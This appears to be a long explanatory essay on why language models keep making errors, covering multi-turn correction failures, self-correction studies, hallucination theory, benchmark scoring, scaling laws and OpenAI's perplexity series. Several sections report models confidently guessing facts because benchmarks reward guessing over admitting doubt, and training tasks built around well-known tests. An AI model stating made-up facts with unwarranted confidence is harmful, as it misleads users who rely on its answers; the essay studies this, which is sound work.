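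This can happen even with a one-line program. Suppose a Python program has to return the last *n* items of a list. One version counts back *n* places from the end, but when *n* is 0 it returns every item, because position 0 in Python is the start of the list. Another version finds the starting position by subtracting *n* from the length of the list. This works when *n* is 0, but for the last five items of a three-item list, the starting position is −2, which in Python means two places from the end, so the program returns two items instead of three. The first version gets this case right. Each version fixes the other's bug, so a model that responds only to the latest complaint will keep swapping them.

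Sutskever said he wasn't sure why models do this, and he gave no figures for how often it happens. He suggested two possible causes, narrow reinforcement learning and training tasks that resemble published tests, but neither explains what goes wrong during the conversation.

### What happens to a correction

A model's parameters, or weights, normally stay the same after release. Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model predicts what comes next. The text it receives is called the context. A correction therefore affects later answers only while it is in the context. It has no effect on a new conversation, and it may disappear from a long one if the software cuts or summarises the oldest messages.

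The context also contains the model's own mistakes. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before. A document that gives a wrong figure once will often repeat it, so a mistake in the context makes a similar mistake more likely. A correction makes it less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it.

Forgetting probably doesn't explain the alternating bugs, because the first complaint is only a few messages old. Copying the original program, which is still in the context, would resolve the latest complaint but bring back the first bug. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models give too much weight to the first and last messages in a conversation. If the conversation began with a request for the program, the first complaint would be in the middle and get too little weight.

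### Asking a model to check its own work

Asking a model to look for its own mistakes is a possible remedy, but it can make the model less accurate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on 200 school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent, and GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent.

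GPT-4's arithmetic score rose to 97.5 per cent when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, which prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The prompt's wording may also have mattered. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points after one review when asked to report any serious problems, but only half a point, or one question in 200, when asked to verify whether the answer was correct. These models are old, and Queen and Zou found in a retest that the related tendency to drop a correct answer when challenged has mostly disappeared.

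A model may leave an error alone because it can't tell what is wrong, or because it doesn't try to correct its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and added that the answer is 3. In the other, "The answer is 3" appeared as the start of the model's own reply. The difference gives a measure of what Tsui calls the blind spot:

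blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors and 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 openly available models was 64.5 per cent.

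None of the 14 models reasoned before answering, but reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer only 4.5 per cent of the time when the error was in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised this to 79.3 per cent, and turning on the reasoning mode raised it to 89.4 per cent. Tsui's explanation is that reasoning models are trained on many examples of self-correction, which ordinary training data rarely includes. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

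"Blind spot" may be a misleading name for part of this gap, because a model can stop after giving an answer but has to reply to a user's message. "Wait" also makes stopping less likely. In addition, Tsui planted the errors. When users presented mistakes that the models had really made, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, so Tsui treats these figures as a minimum for how many errors a model could have corrected but didn't.

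In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that openly available models often recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning, even without special training in long reasoning. Models recover more easily in the middle of a solution than after a finished answer, possibly because they still have work to do.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

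A model can make a mistake in a conversation before the user has complained. Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions, including arithmetic problems and requests for code, and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The last piece is that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before this piece will calculate three hours, but 8 melt every hour, so Jay needs five.

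Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when the models received it all at once. Listing all the pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5 per cent, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. The models' best attempts were 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. They often guessed missing details, answered too soon and then relied on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. A person might also say three hours at first, but the study didn't test how well people revise their answers.

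A smaller test of GPT-4o gives the clearest evidence that the earlier conversation lowers performance. The model scored 90.9 per cent when it received all the pieces in one list and 59.1 per cent when they arrived separately. When the user sent the pieces separately and then repeated the full list in a final message, it scored 76.6 per cent. That message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation lowered the score by about 14 percentage points.

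Newer models still have this problem, which had shrunk only slightly in Laban's own retest. Li, Li and colleagues reported in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o in the same test. The test limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the newer models might lose less in normal use. Neither retest included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

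Li and colleagues also replayed the conversations after replacing every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but caused failures in 195 of 1,329 conversations that had succeeded, raising the success rate from 69 to 75 per cent. In a smaller comparison, filler as long as the original replies helped just as much, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the context. Some of the corrections may be luck, because repeated runs with the same change didn't always give the same result. Removing the earlier replies made programming results worse, perhaps because the model needed code it had already written.

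Mistakes carry over in real conversations too. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 conversations between people and ChatGPT, with the old replies presented as its own. Another model classified 14.3 per cent of the new replies as repeating an error, assumption or habit from an earlier one. In one example, a user asked for a different method of analysing data, and the model kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

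The team then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the mistakes disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This was almost bound to happen, because the new text contained nothing for the model to carry over. But it does show that a long context alone did not cause these mistakes.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models lose track because they misread what the user intends, not because they can't do the task. The same models succeed when they get the full instruction, which fits this explanation. But recognising that a request is incomplete and asking for the rest is also an ability, and users rarely say everything at once.

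### Tests, notes and changing weights

Two tests would stop the alternating bugs in the list program. One asks for no items and checks that the result is empty. The other asks for five items from a list of three and checks that all three come back. If the software runs both tests after every change, neither old version passes both, and the model has to find a third version, which can start at position 0 whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. Lean similarly rejects an invalid proof however often a model proposes it.

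Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a report, have no answer key like the one that protected GPT-4's correct answers.

A summary can keep a correction while leaving out the faulty work around it. In a 2026 study, Huang and colleagues replaced each old reply with a one-sentence summary and found that the results, as judged by GPT-5, were often as good as with the full history or better, with about an eighth of the text. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat all earlier information with each new message, GPT-4o recovered less than a fifth of its lost performance, because its earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. According to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends that when a conversation has gone wrong, the user ask the model to summarise all the requests and then start a new conversation from the summary,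 although a summary can also preserve a wrong assumption.

Continual learning would update a model's weights during use, so that a correction could last beyond the conversation. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever discussed a model that would learn from deployment. But training on a new correction can damage existing skills. Users can also be wrong or malicious, so somebody has to decide which corrections to accept.

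The reversal curse suggests that a correction trained into a model's weights may also be less flexible than one given in its context. A company might therefore need to train the model on many variations of a correction before the model applied it as widely as a person would.

Better training before release could also help. Sutskever explained that in the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model gets a score only when it finishes a task. A value function estimates how well the model is doing during the task, much as a chess player knows before the game ends that losing a piece is bad. Training with a value function could penalise a model as soon as it restored an old bug. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could achieve the same results more slowly without them.

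### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

By March 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered models with million-token contexts, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). That is about 750,000 words, enough for most single tasks and a large set of notes. Using the context better can also help a lot without changing the weights, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

However, a model may not reliably use everything in its context. In a 2025 report quoted in the research notes *long context*, the company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew. Notes have a similar problem, because a model has to find the right one and apply it. If it does this 95 per cent of the time and a job depends on 20 notes, it will get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). A person who has practised a job for a year no longer needs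 to look most of these things up.

The case for contexts and notes is stronger for a single task. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o became unreliable even when an instruction was spread over only two messages, which a lasting memory would not have prevented. Continual learning matters more for work that lasts months and involves thousands of small corrections, but these studies tested only much shorter conversations.

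## Why error rates might level off, and whether they have

A model's error rate might stop falling even if the model remembered every correction. People have proposed several causes, but some would only slow progress, and others would distort test scores without limiting the model.

### Improvement that keeps getting more expensive

As developers add data, parameters or computing power, a model's errors in predicting text usually fall along a curve called a power law, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hot Mess of AI*. For data, the curve is

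error = constant × data^(−α)

If α is 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error by about 7 per cent, because 2^(−0.1) is 0.933. Halving the error takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much data. Halving it again takes another ten, for a total of about a million times the original amount. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so halving its error just once would take more than 15,000 trillion.

On an ordinary graph this curve seems to level off, but it has no floor. A curve with a floor has an extra term:

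error = floor + constant × data^(−α)

It is hard to tell from a few measurements whether an error rate is falling towards a floor or towards zero. Suppose it falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent after ten doublings of the training data. After five doublings, it would have been 14.1 per cent with no floor and 13.5 per cent with a floor of 6 per cent. The gap becomes clear only much later. After twenty doublings, the error rate would be 5 per cent without the floor and 7.1 per cent with it, but reaching that point would take a million times the original data.

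The law also assumes that the developer keeps using the same method. A better one can lower the constant or raise α, so we can't use the curve to predict what happens after the method changes.

In addition, the error in these laws measures how well a model predicts text, not the share of questions it gets wrong. If a model always picks the likelier of two answers, raising its probability for the right one from 49 to 51 per cent changes its answer from wrong to right but hardly changes its average prediction error.

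### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model must make errors on facts that follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday, even if its training text contains no errors. They expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

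The proof builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two other people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, and Turing's method takes that share, 2 in 10, as its estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. The model may well have memorised those two people's birthdays. Its errors come from people it has never read about, and the share of single mentions is an estimate of how often those people will come up.

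The theorem sets a lower limit that holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ share of single mentions − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *W* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because training could easily improve the predictions of a badly calibrated model.

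If there are a billion examples and a fifth of them are single mentions, the limit is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.005, or about 19 per cent, before subtracting δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

The theorem also assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact has only one possible wording, that the training text is free of errors, and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways.

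The assumption that answers are random is the most important one for the dispute about abstraction, because it excludes questions whose answers follow a rule. A model that can carry digits need not fail on a sum just because it appeared only once in the training data. But even a model that abstracted perfectly would not know an unpublished birthday, so errors of this kind are not evidence that models can't abstract.

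An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this earlier limit no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough. Adding an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen statements avoids this problem.

This floor applies only to pretrained models that stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never invent a fact if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Later training can move a model towards that behaviour, and a search tool can supply facts the model never learned. The floor can also fall if developers find more text about the same people, since fewer facts will then appear only once.

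### Why models keep guessing

Later training often fails to stop the guessing because of how developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way.

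They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers, and subtract points for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t* and the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

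This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the required confidence is 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3). At 60 per cent confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this, because they think a separate test for made-up facts won't change much if the main tests still reward guessing. They are probably right about the incentive, but developers can reduce errors without waiting for new tests. GPT-5-thinking-mini already makes far fewer errors than o4-mini because it declines more questions, which helps users even though it gives no more correct answers.

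### Small slips in a long task

Any long task gives a model many chances to make the kind of slip that can ruin a long Tower of Hanoi solution. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so 90 per cent of the time.

A model can keep failing at long tasks while its error rate per step is still falling. Halving that rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete with the same chance of success. If the rate started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the model would almost always fail a 10,000-step task for several years and then improve quickly. Its success rate would be only 4 per cent after five years, but 46 per cent after seven and 82 per cent after nine.

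The calculation also shows that the length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a model would reach 69 steps at the 50 per cent standard and 22 at the 80 per cent standard, a ratio of about three. In March 2025 METR reported that the 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent ones, and that both had been growing at a similar rate. The larger ratio suggests that slips do not explain all the failures, and that some tasks are much harder for models than others of the same length.

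The calculation assumes that a model never corrects its errors. If it corrected nine out of ten, an error rate of 1 per cent per step would in effect fall to 0.1 per cent, and its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. Better checking could therefore help as much as making fewer errors.

### Which errors voting can remove

Taking a majority vote over many attempts corrects random slips, as in the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, but makes systematic errors almost certain. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer and the model gets it right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 101 attempts will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same vote will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

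DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday fall between these cases. The model gave three different dates, but a vote would be very unlikely to pick the right one because the model lacked that information. Comparing the dates would still be useful, since such disagreement on a factual question is a good sign that the model is guessing.

Hägele and colleagues measured the two kinds of error with a standard formula from statistics:

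error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. If you average *E* attempts, the formula becomes

error = bias² + variance ÷ *E*

If bias² is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, a single attempt has an error of 0.4. Averaging 32 attempts lowers the error to 0.109, but averaging more can't lower it below 0.1. The team collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the formula predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same.

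### How the mix changes as models grow

Hägele and colleagues then tested which kind of error remains as models get larger, using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model spent reasoning about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose as models got larger, although that trend was noisy.

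In a simpler experiment, the team trained transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to that point, and their bias (consistent error) shrank much faster with size than their variance (inconsistent error).

Variance also made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers split each model's answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

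The share of error due to variance can rise even when both bias and variance fall, so a rising share doesn't show that larger models get worse. For example, if bias² falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error falls from 0.4 to 0.15, while the share due to variance rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

The results count somewhat against the idea that newer models are stuck with a fixed set of wrong answers. On hard questions, at least in this family of models, the remaining errors are increasingly ones that more attempts can remove. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and comparing sizes within one family is an imperfect substitute for comparing successive generations. Averaging over attempts is also impractical for many real tasks, because a model can answer a science question 32 times but can't start over after deleting the wrong file or sending the wrong email.

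### When the test stops measuring progress

An error rate can also appear to level off because the test has faults, such as the wrong answers in the key for about 8 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' altered arithmetic questions. Suppose that a model's true error rate on those questions halves from 4 to 2 per cent:

measured error = faulty share + (1 − faulty share) × true error

The measured error falls only from 11.7 to 9.8 per cent, so a model that has become twice as reliable seems to have improved by about a sixth. A score well above 92 per cent would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce some of the answer key's errors.

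Faulty questions are common in benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both had them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Epoch AI has since begun publishing reviews of benchmarks, and some widely used ones have severe problems.

Even a test without faults becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score. Mowshowitz points out that scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve, because most tests contain a narrower range of difficulty than their designers think. Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit with each generation, and its score is

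score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability))

Starting from an ability of 0, successive generations of the model score 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99 per cent. Their error rates are 50, 27, 12, 4.7, 1.8 and 0.7 per cent. Each later generation removes about 60 per cent of the errors that remain, even though the gains in score shrink from 23 points to about 1. Anyone checking whether progress has stopped should therefore look at the errors as well as the score, and then move to a harder test.

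Conversely, a rising score on a new test doesn't show that models' progress has sped up, because they may only have reached the steep part of the test's curve.

### Training problems that are too easy or too hard

A real plateau in a model's ability can come from the choice of training problems. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the average:

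adjustment = (score of the attempt − average score) ÷ average distance from the average

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt gets an adjustment of +2 and each wrong one gets about −0.67. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 99 per cent of the time, it will get all eight attempts right in 92 per cent of cases.

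Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, tested what happens when the problems keep pace with the model. They used programs that generate puzzles with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice and the number of faces on each. For each problem, they calculated

room to learn = (1 if any attempt was right, otherwise 0) − share of attempts that were right

This value is highest when the model succeeds only once, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The method chose settings with a high average value and altered them to produce problems slightly different from the ones the model was just beginning to solve.

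In one task, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had to calculate the exact probability of a dice roll. With the standard methods, it improved for about 100 to 200 training steps and then levelled off, scoring 33.3 per cent with the best of them. With frontier learning, it was still improving after 500 steps and reached 71.8 per cent. On the hard settings, it scored 72.6 per cent with frontier learning and below 5.5 per cent with the standard methods.

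The model needed a series of problems that it could sometimes solve. The standard methods started with settings from across the whole range of difficulty, so a lack of hard problems does not explain their failure. Variety alone didn't help either. One method drew new settings at every step without tracking which were useful, and it reached only 23.4 per cent.

The standard results alone could have wrongly suggested that a model of this size could not learn the task, since the same model went on to more than double the score. The same mistake could happen on a much larger scale. If developers build their training tasks around well-known tests, as Sutskever and Karpathy suspect, a model will stop learning from those tasks once it has mastered the tests, even if it still has much to learn.

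But this study doesn't show whether that has happened at any company. The models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test problems came from the same programs as the training problems, though with settings not used in training, so the gain was in what Chollet calls local generalisation. The gains on two other puzzles were much smaller, and on the hardest decimal arithmetic, frontier learning did no better than the other methods after 200 steps.

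### A plateau that ended

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusually long record of how well its models predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the models' log-perplexity, which is the same as the prediction error in the power laws:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, where lower is better, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, scored about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the actual next token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

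The change between those figures was uneven. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although they came out almost three years apart. The figure then fell steeply during 2026. Anyone looking only at this measure at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models had reached a floor.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that companies had stopped making their pretraining runs so much larger because they were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models, such as training them to reason. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 of the necessary chips at the start of 2025, and that pretraining GPT-5 would have required at least 200,000 of them to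 continue the earlier trend. Epoch AI expected the drop in computing power from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. OpenAI attributes the later acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

The models also kept improving while their pretraining stood still. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, so one saturated test is less likely to hide progress. It reports that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The index's scale is arbitrary, so we can't tell from the straight line how fast errors fell, only that progress had not stopped. Because pretraining stood still, it is also less surprising that Pleiss and colleagues found slowing gains in chess when models did little reasoning.

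### How far to trust the perplexity series

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about trends in AI, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that the test data is small. The data also comes only from OpenAI's own code, and a model could improve at predicting code without improving as much at everything else.

OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also distort the figures, as it is unclear whether they allow for it. If a model gives each of two tokens a probability of ½, its log-perplexity is 0.69 per token. If a new tokeniser joins the two into one token, the same prediction has a probability of ¼ and a log-perplexity of 1.39, although the model is no worse. A tokeniser with longer tokens can therefore hide an improvement, which may explain some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. But a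 change made in 2024 can't explain a fall that began two years later.

Microsoft has since tested one of its models on the same data with the same tokeniser. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 0.819, roughly the same as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that other companies' models can also reach low scores, though a single result can't confirm the shape of the curve. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies might need to measure error per byte instead of per token, which would make models with different tokenisers comparable.

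Log-perplexity also doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning before answering, and a model with lower log-perplexity could still repeat a systematic error. Pachocki believes that better prediction led to the new mathematical abilities, but Mowshowitz points out that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, so prediction and mathematical ability could have improved together without one causing the other.

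This series must have a floor, because no model can predict every token of a text with certainty. OpenAI says it doesn't know where the floor is, and how much of the avoidable error recent progress has removed depends heavily on it. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16 per cent of that error if the floor is zero, 37 per cent if it is 0.5, and 71 per cent if it is 0.7. Pachocki expects models to reach between 0.68 and 0.7, so he evidently thinks the floor is no higher than that. As models approach it, he expects log-perplexity to fall more slowly while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. If he is right, the next flat stretch in the curve will be even harder to interpret than the last one.
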